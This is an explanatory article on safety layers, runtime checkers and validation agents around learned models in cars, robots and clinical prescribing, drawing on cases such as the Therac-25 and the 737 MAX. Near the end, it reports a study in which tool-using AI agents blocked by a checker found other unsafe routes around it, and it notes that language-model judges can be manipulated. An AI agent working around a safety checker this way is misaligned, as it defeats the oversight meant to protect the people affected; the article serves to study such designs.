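# Safety Layers and Validation Agents Around Learned Models in Medicine and Autonomous Systems

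## What it means to surround a learned model with safety layers

A safety layer is a separate component that checks each decision a machine-learning system proposes and can allow, change or block it before it takes effect. Engineers put these layers around software that drives cars, flies aircraft and doses insulin, and around language models that advise patients or renew prescriptions. The practice comes from the interlocks on older dangerous machinery, which were circuits and mechanical stops that made certain actions impossible regardless of what the operator or computer commanded.

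### From proposal to action

The *learned model* is the component that engineers train on data. Its output is only a proposal, such as a trajectory for the next few seconds, a dose or a piece of advice. A *checker* is a separate component that evaluates the proposal before it takes effect. A *safety-constraint layer* is a checker that applies explicit rules and can block or change a decision. A *validation agent* is a checker that is itself a learned model, usually a language model reviewing another model's output. The *fallback* is what the system does after a checker refuses a proposal. For example, a car brakes, an insulin pump returns to its low, steady basal rate, or a clinical system refers the patient to a doctor. A *handoff* is the passing of a refused or doubtful decision to a person.

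The enforcement step itself can be very small. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives it as a single rule, which in simpler notation reads:

$$x = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \in A, \\ b & \text{if } p \notin A. \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the command the vehicle carries out at a given moment, $p$ is the command the planner proposed, $A$ is the set of commands the checker admits, and $b$ is the fallback. The difficulty lies in determining $A$ and $b$, which the formula treats as given. Deciding which commands are admissible depends on sensor readings that may be wrong, and the fallback must be a safe action that is actually available at that moment. Many checkers can also change the command slightly instead of replacing it.

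When a driverless car comes up behind a van stopped in its lane, *AutoAgent0* (2026), a software runtime for autonomous driving, runs an admission check on the driving model's proposals. If none passes, the runtime plans a recovery manoeuvre, such as a path round the van, and checks that too. A path that passes goes to the controller, which makes the car follow it. While the car moves, separate guards specific to the manoeuvre monitor the updated scene, and a new hazard or a stall triggers braking or a fresh plan. If no admissible path exists, the car brakes. This braking does not have to pass the admission check, and it does not carry the same assurance as a verified path. Braking is often the right response, and a car stopped at the kerb is normally in a *safe state*, a condition the system can enter and remain in without causing harm. But a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway may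 not be, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

The fallback can do much more than brake. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, described one such design in a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, a model called Alpamayo, trained end to end from camera input to steering, runs beside a conventional driving program that NVIDIA built to be fully traceable. A "policy and safety evaluator" picks which of them drives. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* presents the car's system as driver assistance, so there is still a human driver. By contrast, the separate onboard layer in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is itself AI-based.

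A clinical example is the pilot Utah began in January 2026, in which an AI agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of eligible drugs at 192. The patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the system reviews their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Two explicit rules apply regardless of the agent's assessment. The pilot excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables, and the company checks prescriptions against a drug-interaction database, as its co-founder told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). According to TechTarget, the AI itself escalates cases, so a mistake it makes without any sign of uncertainty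 goes forward unless the database or a physician catches it.

In Doctronic's Utah pilot, doctors review the AI's first 250 renewals in each category of medication before it may process that category independently, Fortune (2026) reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the first five months the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time. So in roughly six of every hundred cases, the agent would have renewed and the physician disagreed. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the renewal was dangerous, the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. But automated checks will have to deal with such cases once the routine review ends.

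### Why the checker sits outside the model

Engineers can verify a conventional controller against a specification, a document that states what the output should be for each input. Nobody has such a document for "drive sensibly" or "advise this patient well". People train models for these jobs largely because they have plenty of examples but no adequate rules. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that exhaustive specification, testing and offline validation all become infeasible once a robot works in settings with no fixed list of tasks and hazards.

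Partial specifications are much easier to write than complete ones. An engineer who cannot define good driving can still write a rule that the planned path must not cross the space another car is about to occupy. A checker needs only the partial rule, and its code can be small enough for people to inspect line by line, even though the model remains opaque. Control engineers already had a version of this for ordinary software in the Simplex architecture, where a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one.

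Testing does not fill the gap, because the failures that matter most are rare. If a model makes a fatal error once in a hundred million miles, a million miles of trials will most likely pass without one. The same would be true if the error rate were ten times higher. Huang said more loosely that "nobody knows until you drive it forever" that the car will be perfectly safe. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) therefore treats monitoring during operation as a complement to verification beforehand, for use where verification is insufficient.

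Safety layers are built on the assumption that the checker is easier to get right than the model and that the two fail on different occasions. This is plausible for collision geometry. It is much less plausible for judging whether medical advice suits a particular patient, because the checker would need much of the model's own competence to do that.

### The Therac-25

The standard cautionary case, which involves no machine learning, is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed its history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The machine's predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, grew out of older machines that could run without a computer, and the computer merely added convenience. The Therac-20 kept mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. AECL designed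 the Therac-25 for computer control from the start, gave more of the safety functions to software, and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection. One programmer wrote the code in assembly language over several years.

Clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Investigators later found that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to the deaths at Tyler, Texas. The error had injured nobody on the Therac-20 because hardware interlocks contained its effects. The Therac-25 lacked those interlocks, so the case comes closer to a controlled comparison than most evidence for an independent safety layer.

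Some tasks in the Therac-25's software cross-checked the prescription data and reported the result to the task that ran the treatment. They did so through shared variables without proper synchronisation, and the resulting timing errors played an important part in the accidents. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause defeats two components. The chambers that measured radiation could also fail. When the beam struck without the usual scanning to spread it, they saturated and indicated a low dose, so an independent interlock that relied on them would have let the beam through. The *trusted base* of a safety claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold, including sensors and actuators as well as the checker.

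AECL's safety analysis from March 1983 left out software errors. It assigned a probability of $10^{-11}$ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" without justifying the figure. After the accidents, the company added an interlock on the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that halts the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained the reasoning in 1987. The machines had run for thousands of hours without accident, and testing was unlikely to expose every error that depended on split-second timing, so designers had to prevent catastrophic results when errors did occur. People make nearly the same argument about learned models today.

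Leveson and Turner blame the accidents not only on AECL's failure to keep the interlocks but also on poor software engineering and the company's slow response, and they warn against settling on any single cause. The industry did not reliably learn even to keep hardware backups. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's review of practice thirty years on, found that software still often replaces them in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants.

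### The case for modular guardrails

Interlocks of the Therac kind protect against physical excess, such as too much radiation or too little distance. Kim and colleagues want to extend the protection to bad judgement, and theirs is the fullest current statement of the layered design. Their subject is robots that run on foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, which robots now use to recognise objects, plan tasks and sometimes command the motors directly. They divide safety into three kinds:

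- *Action safety* means staying within physical constraints: no collisions, no joint beyond its range, no excessive force.
- *Decision safety* means that the behaviour is appropriate in context. A robot that sets a soft toy on a hot stove may break no physical limit.
- *Human-centred safety* means that the people nearby find the robot predictable, understandable and worthy of trust over repeated dealings.

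Their main claim is that no mechanism can secure all three in open-ended settings if it works only inside the model or at a single level of the robot's software. A physical filter cannot detect that a particular way of handing over a knife is dangerous. A language model might be able to, but it runs too slowly to prevent a collision.

One proposed guardrail for robots has two layers. A monitoring and evaluation layer monitors the robot's perceptions, plans and motor commands through its own channels and produces risk signals. An intervention layer acts on those signals at two points. Its decision gate screens plans, and if it rejects one, the planner tries again or the system asks the user a question. Its action gate constrains motor commands, for instance by replacing a command with one inside a known safe set. Every proposed action must pass through the intervention layer before it reaches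 the motors. The guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible. Its parts should be separately testable and replaceable.

One scenario shows why the two gates have to cooperate. A robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and stop the robot while it was still holding the pan. When the gates cooperate, the monitor turns the hazard into a keep-out zone around the child, with a clearance of 1.0 metre instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough just to avoid a collision. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain that distance, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

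The main rival view is that developers should train safety into the model itself, through human feedback or written principles. Kim and colleagues grant that this improves typical behaviour, but they object that when the training fails in an unforeseen situation, nothing outside the model stops a bad decision from reaching the motors. They also reject external add-ons that cover only one kind of safety, because control-theoretic filters miss hazards that depend on meaning, language-model judges can hallucinate or be manipulated and cannot guarantee physical safety, and methods that infer human preferences cannot enforce anything.

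The paper argues from scenarios and reports no experiment. Its case for action safety is persuasive, because a physical limit holds however the plan was produced. Its case for decision safety is weaker. The household robot's monitor uses a language model as judge, a method the paper criticizes others for relying on alone. The paper acknowledges that models from different companies can share training data and design choices, and so may fail together. In another example, a robot's model maps images and instructions straight to motor commands, so the decision gate has no explicit plan to screen and the design provides mainly action safety. An advocate of training safety into the model could fairly ask what a second foundation model adds if it shares the blind spots of the one it is judging. The answer depends on how often the two models err together, which would have to be measured.

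*Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) makes a less demanding proposal. A hard-coded layer with no AI in it would validate every action of a small device, so that no language model could overheat a boiler or move a robotic arm outside its limits. Like Kim and colleagues, Rüb and Gerhards offer no measurements, but an engineer can test a temperature limit directly.

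### Three claims about a safety layer

Defenders of these designs may claim that the layer enforces its rules, that it reduces harm, or that the whole system is safe. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the others.

A layer enforces its rules if every decision passes through it and it lets through none that breaks a rule. Engineers can sometimes prove this mathematically, given assumptions about the sensors and the machine. The proof does not show that the rules are the right ones, because a layer can perfectly enforce a bad rule, such as the one that makes the robot freeze while holding the hot pan.

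The claim that a layer reduces harm compares the system with and without it. The benefit depends on *coverage*, the share of the model's dangerous decisions that the checker detects and makes harmless. The cost comes from each *false alarm*, an intervention against a decision that would have been safe. Suppose that over some period a model makes $d$ dangerous decisions, each of which would cause an accident, that the checker has coverage $c$, and that it raises $f$ false alarms, of which a fraction $h$ cause accidents of their own. The number of accidents changes from $d$ to

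$$d(1-c) + fh,$$

so the layer helps only if $cd > fh$. Some invented figures show how this can go wrong. With ten dangerous decisions and 90% coverage, one accident remains. If the checker also slams on the brakes 500 times without need, and one such stop in fifty leads to a rear-end collision, it adds ten more, and the car was safer without it. The reverse can also happen: a validation agent that offers no guarantee, and misses a third of the dangerous decisions, may still prevent a great deal of harm if its false alarms cost little.

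A claim that the whole system is safe covers the model, the checker, the fallback, the sensors and any person who receives a handoff. It makes sense only for a stated *operational design domain*, the roads, weather or patient groups for which the developer claims safety. It also needs numbers, such as the checker's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when it needs to act. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that uses this evidence to support the claim for a stated use. Regulators ask for something similar. NVIDIA, writing about robotaxis, describes the requirement as proof that the overall system behaves reliably, isolates faults and stays within the boundaries its designers set.

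In February 1987, while AECL was still repairing the Therac-25, the FDA accepted in an internal memorandum, reproduced by Leveson and Turner, that the company's plan could reasonably be expected to correct the particular defects it addressed. The agency could not say the same about the ability of the entire system to protect patients from other faults. Eight days earlier, after another overdose at Yakima in Washington State, it had declared the machine defective and asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using it for routine treatment. Once the hardware protection was in place, Miller still would not say that every software fault was gone. He was confident only that the new safety features would "prevent future catastrophic consequences of failure".

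## Turning hazards into rules a machine can check

A safety-constraint layer can test only conditions that someone has written in terms of quantities it can measure or look up. To write them, designers list the harms they want to prevent, find the decisions that could cause each one, and state a condition that excludes those decisions. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites a simple rule from robotics that forbids a robot to exceed a speed $v_0$ while its arm is unfolded. A computer can check this rule many times a second because it can read both the speed and the position of the arm, but most harms are harder to turn into rules.

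### Working backwards from the harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for deriving safety constraints from hazards. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the Therac-25 investigation, based it on the view that accidents come from inadequate control over a whole system and can happen even when every part works. In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the analysis begins with losses, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. Analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" is a hazard, while a hydraulic leak is only a possible cause of one. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because "the aircraft is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify a condition to test. Analysts invert the hazard to get the constraint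 that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

The analysts next draw a diagram of which component or person commands which, and what feedback comes back. For every command they look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen, and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- The brakes do not engage during the landing roll, although the crew has armed them.
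- They engage during a normal takeoff.
- They engage too late after touchdown.
- They release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might occur and write requirements to prevent it. A layer that can only veto commands would help with unwanted braking at takeoff, but not with brakes that never engage.

In the diagram, a learned model is one more controller. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, which requires reinterpreting the steps for a trained network. Listing the dangerous commands is much easier than explaining why a network would issue one, because the list depends on the command and the situation, not on how the controller reached its decision.

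*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a prototype robot whose two arms support patients who cannot hold the posture a breast X-ray requires. It combines STPA with SHARD, an older technique in which analysts take each service the robot performs and ask what happens if the robot omits it, performs it unasked, performs it early or late, or gets a value wrong. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from people misreading the robot's state, with no component at fault. In MammoBot's design, the arms can move and the X-ray can fire only after the system has met three conditions that a computer can test: it has verified the patient's posture, confirmed that it is ready and received the radiographer's approval.

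ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) is the international standard for risk management of medical devices, including software. It sets out a process in which the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. ISO confirmed the standard as current in 2025. Its use of the word "hazard" can confuse people who come from STPA. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* gives a software error as an example of a hazard, but Leveson and Thomas would call that error a cause. Their "hazard" is closer to what ISO calls a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the source of harm.

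A more important difference is that ISO 14971 requires an estimate of risk, while STPA works from the worst case. Estimates can be badly wrong, as AECL's were for the Therac-25. But no team can write a rule against every conceivable harm, and ranking harms by risk helps it decide where to start. The two approaches work well together if a team uses STPA to find the dangerous decisions and ISO 14971 to set priorities and later check that each rule works.

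### The minimum following distance

The *STPA Handbook* lists a vehicle that does not maintain a safe distance from obstacles as an example hazard. Inverting this hazard gives the rule "keep a safe distance", which a computer cannot check until someone specifies the distance in metres. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) did so in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

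Suppose two cars are driving in a single lane, and the checker protects the rear one. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car suddenly brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking the designers assume it can do. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$ until it stops.

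During the response time the rear car covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches the speed $v_r + a\rho$. A car that brakes steadily at rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs a distance $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the rear car travels another $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$, while the front car travels $v_f^2/2b_f$ in all. The gap at the start has to make up the difference:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

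This compares only the cars' stopping positions, so the proof must also show that they do not collide before stopping. It assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one ($b_r < b_f$). Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the beginning or at the end.

With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the terms are

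$$10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ metres}.$$

RSS pairs this distance with a "proper response". While the gap exceeds $d_{\min}$, the rule does not restrict the learned model's driving. When the gap falls to $d_{\min}$, the car must brake at $b_r$ or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never runs into the one ahead, provided the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof for this direction of travel in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the rule reduces a question about the future to a condition on present values, which a checker can evaluate.

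The theorem covers only collisions that the automated car would cause. It excludes cases where nothing could protect the car, such as when it is in the middle lane of a motorway and the vehicles on all sides close in on it. RSS formalises a duty of care, in which each driver may make reasonable assumptions about the others.

### What the braking assumption does to the answer

The speeds in the formula come from sensors, but somebody has to choose the braking rates. The required gap changes a great deal with that choice, even with everything else in the example held constant:

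| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 95.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 20.5 |

The last two rows show that a slippery road does not by itself require an enormous gap, because the front car also takes longer to stop. The danger arises when the follower has less grip than the car in front. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a lead car that brakes on a cleared track through the snow while the follower's tyres, slightly to one side, are on ice. A checker that assumed equal grip for both cars would then accept less than a quarter of the distance needed.

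Koopman and colleagues gave an example with both cars travelling at 25 m/s, in which the minimum gap ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres depending on the braking assumed. No fixed setting is sensible across that range. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that if the front car might stop instantly, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. They argued that regulators should set the assumed values, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another.

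Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, propose instead dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as a flat dry motorway or an icy hill, each with its own limits on braking. The proof holds inside each domain, but it is uncertain whether the car has selected the right one, which depends on sensing and on prior knowledge such as a weather forecast.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives that selection to a learned model. Every two seconds, the model interprets images to label the road as dry, wet or snowy and to classify the weather and light. A fixed mapping turns the labels into values for grip and visibility, which set the limits for a controller running twenty times a second. The system completed every trial in the CARLA driving simulator and outperformed a conventional controller. But the labels match the conditions the simulator offered, plus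 manually added snow, and none covers ice. A wrong label can loosen the safety rule itself, so the learned model becomes part of the trusted base.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original proof doesn't cover. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula gives a required gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front one. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres during its response time and another 1.1 metres before the speeds match, so the cars collide before they stop if the initial gap is under about 1.9 metres. They added a second condition to cover this case.

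### A weekly methotrexate prescription

Methotrexate suppresses the immune system, and people with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take a low dose once a week. Taking that dose every day by mistake can cause fatal bone marrow damage. The kidneys clear the drug, so it accumulates when they work poorly, and the antibiotic trimethoprim adds to its toxicity. The example rules below check for these hazards in prescriptions proposed by a language model. Their thresholds resemble common clinical limits but are only illustrative. Kidney function is given as the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in mL/min/1.73 m², which laboratories calculate from a blood test.

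| Harm | Rule | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Daily dosing by mistake | One dose every seven days, on a named weekday | Block |
| Overdose | No more than 25 mg in any seven days, across all active prescriptions | Block |
| Accumulation of the drug | eGFR of at least 60, from a test in the past three months | Block below 30; otherwise refer to a doctor |
| Dangerous combination | No current trimethoprim, alone or in a combined tablet | Block |

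The methotrexate rules overlap, but each catches errors the others miss. A proposal of 15 mg a day breaks both the frequency rule and the dose rule. A proposal of 2.5 mg a day adds up to only 17.5 mg a week, so only the frequency rule stops it. If two clinics each prescribe 15 mg a week, each prescription looks normal, and only a check on the combined total catches the overdose. The rules must also state which uses they cover, because oncologists give doses hundreds of times larger, with other drugs to protect the patient.

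Suppose a 58-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks to renew her methotrexate, 15 mg every Monday. Her eGFR was 85 last month and she takes nothing that interacts with the drug. The renewal passes every rule, but her message mentions that for ten days she has had a dry cough and has become breathless on the stairs. Methotrexate occasionally causes lung inflammation that can kill, and a careful doctor would stop the drug until the cause of her symptoms was clear.

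A rule that blocked renewal after any cough would catch her case, but it would also interrupt treatment for everyone with a cold, and some of them would have an arthritis flare as a result. Telling a dangerous cough from a harmless one takes questions, an examination and perhaps a scan. The table also ignores pregnancy, in which methotrexate can cause miscarriage and birth defects. That gap is simpler to fix with one more row, which would include a referral if the patient's pregnancy status is unknown.

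### Compiling clinical guidelines

Hospitals can draw such rules from guidelines that medical societies already publish, instead of inventing them drug by drug. Researchers have spent two decades developing formal languages for these guidelines, including GLIF and PROforma. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Zheng, Chua and colleagues want to apply this work to AI agents in cancer care and intensive care. Their "constraint-first runtime" would turn each request into a plan of database queries, tool calls and language model calls, with checks before, between and after them, rather than wait for a model to write its advice and then filter the text.

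The main example is a patient with metastatic colorectal cancer and an activating mutation in the KRAS gene. A language model might suggest cetuximab, which does not help patients with such tumours. The runtime would look up the mutation, detect the forbidden combination of gene variant and drug class, and replace the recommendation with a logged warning. For sepsis, the rules would encode a three-hour bundle of tasks: measuring lactate, taking blood cultures before antibiotics, and giving broad-spectrum antibiotics and fluids.

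Zheng and colleagues accept that not all of a guideline can be turned into code. They would compile into hard constraints only the "computable subset", meaning the contraindications and fixed steps that leave little to interpretation. Breaching a hard constraint would count as a failure of the agent. Passages that call for judgement would become soft norms, which a clinician could override by signing and recording a reason. In the methotrexate case, the rule against daily dosing belongs among the hard constraints, while a rule about the cough would be a soft norm at best.

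Nobody has built the runtime yet, so there are no results to judge it by. Zheng and colleagues propose running each package of rules on the records of past patients and counting how often it would have refused sound treatment or permitted harmful treatment. This is a good test, and the error rates would be more useful than any argument about whether medicine can be formalised.

Translating prose into rules is a weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, 2026), a review of research since 2022, calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated instructions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. The task was not clinical, and newer models may well do better, but mistranslation is a problem because the checker will enforce the wrong rule exactly as written.

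Software can find some mistakes in a finished set of rules. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a calendar agent that must withhold unrelated private information and notify attendees when an event changes. Developers turn these requirements into constraints on information flow and the order of actions, and the modelling tool Alloy searches action sequences up to a limited length for violations. The search can find a leak that the developers meant to forbid but their rules permit, though it can't detect privacy requirements they missed because they didn't ask the attendees.

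### Conflicts, exceptions and old rules

The RSS rules for cars in a lane are designed not to conflict with each other. Each nearby car limits how much the automated car may accelerate, and a car that obeys the lowest limit obeys them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

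Prohibitions on prescribing are similarly easy to reconcile, because refusing to prescribe satisfies all of them. Duties to act are harder to reconcile with other rules. If a nurse cannot draw blood for cultures from a patient with sepsis, the rule that cultures must come before antibiotics blocks the antibiotics that the three-hour rule requires. The designers have to rank the two rules in advance, and the deadline should take priority, since mortality rises with each hour of delay while the cultures mainly help doctors refine the treatment later.

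Even a textbook rule can have exceptions. In June 2024 the FDA approved cetuximab together with adagrasib, a drug that targets the KRAS mutation G12C, for patients with colorectal cancer who had already had chemotherapy. A constraint that forbids cetuximab and related drugs for every activating KRAS mutation, as in Zheng and colleagues' example, would flag this approved treatment as an error. The constraint is easy to fix, but if nobody notices the problem, clinicians learn to dismiss the warning and may keep dismissing it when it is right. Zheng and colleagues cite override rates of about 90% for drug alerts that were not tailored to the patient.

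Some cancer guidelines change several times a year. Zheng and colleagues propose that each hospital lock in the version it uses, so that an auditor can later reconstruct which rules applied to a decision. That makes the record reliable, but an obsolete rule stays in force until someone replaces it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* lists establishing, approving and revising such requirements as an open problem for developers. In practice, a hospital would need to name someone who reads the new guideline and has the authority to change the rule.

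### Harms nobody listed

Every rule above began with a harm that somebody had already thought of. Critics object that a checker lets through any harm its rules don't cover, and Törngren and colleagues accept that engineers can hardly foresee every driving situation. Koopman and colleagues mention a boulder that stops the lead car faster than any brakes could, a lead car that swerves aside to reveal a much slower one, and a road covered in spilled slime eels. Their correction to the distance formula is perhaps better evidence that engineers overlook hazards, since it concerned two cars in one lane, the simplest case in the theory.

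Hasuo also grants that a complete list for driving would take an enormous effort, but argues that an incomplete one is still useful. Rules that cover only following and cutting in still protect the car in those situations, and they leave it no worse off at an unusual junction they don't cover. The list can also grow, and Hasuo argues that a proved rule never needs to be withdrawn. That claim is convincing for the mathematics of braking but less so for the assumed braking rates, and it does not hold in medicine, where even the KRAS rule eventually needed an exception.

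The reply also assumes that blocking a known harm does not push the model into an unknown one. Dantas describes a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools. A checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A partial list works best when a blocked action triggers a fixed fallback, such as braking or a referral, and the model cannot keep trying until an action passes.

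Designers can also list what the system may do and block everything else. Utah's prescription pilot restricts the agent to a fixed list of drugs, which automatically excludes any drug that nobody considered. Koopman and colleagues similarly use a defensive mode, usually a stop, for conditions outside every domain they have defined. Allowing only what is listed causes more false alarms. It also still depends on which facts the designers chose to check. The woman with the cough would be renewing a permitted drug at a permitted dose, so a system that checked only the drug and dose would approve the renewal.

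## Giving the checker reliable information about the road or the patient

A correct rule can approve a dangerous decision if its inputs are wrong. In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 20 m/s, the distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires a gap of 40.4 metres. That calculation depends on perception software, which turns raw sensor signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. If the software reports the front car's speed as 23 m/s, the formula requires only 32.3 metres, and the checker accepts a gap eight metres too short.

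Perception is therefore part of the trusted base whenever the checker relies on it. Designers of traditional safety monitors often assume that perception is accurate, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out. This assumption is reasonable for a factory robot that compares its braking distance with a laser measurement, but much less so for a car that has to tell pedestrians from vehicles, because that task requires a neural network, and there is no full specification to verify the network against.

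### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show how a bad sensor reading can make a protective function dangerous, although they involved no machine learning. The MAX has larger engine housings than earlier 737s, which reduced its pitch stability just before a stall, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. To satisfy the certification rules, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air becomes too high. Every MAX has two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

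On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated a high angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances the following March, killing 157.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents that Boeing's engineers had raised the problem years earlier. In December 2015, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the regulator's behalf asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Six months later, another employee asked what would happen if the angle data were faulty. A colleague replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately", but it did not shut down in either crash. Software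 can respond to bad data only if it can recognise them, and with one sensor it can at best look for implausible values.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of control it had over the tail as separate safety issues. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, the redesigned system compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once, and always lets the pilot counteract it with the control column. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* reports that MCAS ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

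Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which one, so the system needs an acceptable fallback for when they disagree. The MAX has one, because a pilot who knows how the plane behaves near a stall can fly it without MCAS. Comparison also fails if both sensors are wrong in the same way. An Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in November 2008 after water froze inside two of its three angle sensors and left both stuck at nearly the same angle. The limit on how hard MCAS can push would still help in such a case, since it doesn't depend on the sensors being right.

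### Why a car's checker cannot simply look for itself

A designer could try to remove the main perception software from the trusted base by giving the checker a simpler perception system of its own. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, considered this for cars and decided it would not work. They wanted a checker, which they call a monitor, to have three properties:

- *Verifiable*: it is small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively.
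- *Tolerant*: it intervenes only when the proposed action would be unsafe.
- *Sensitive*: it prevents accidents across a wide range of typical conditions, and does not merely make them less severe.

A monitor should be sensitive, intervening when the car is in danger, and tolerant, not intervening when it is safe. It could easily achieve just one of these, by never letting the car move or by never intervening. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor needs sophisticated perception to achieve both, and that this makes it too complex to verify.

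One example is a car driving through snow with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by reflecting laser light off its surroundings. Some of the light reflects off snowflakes. If the monitor doesn't try to identify snow and brakes only when at least 10% of the measured points lie within a critical distance, it will miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer than 10% of the points. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle, but snow could then make the car brake on an empty road. An algorithm that separates snowflakes from obstacles would solve the problem but would complicate the monitor.

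Existing systems each lack some desirable property. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple and seldom intervenes without need, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. An RSS checker that uses the car's full perception system can be tolerant and sensitive, but it depends on software that nobody has verified.

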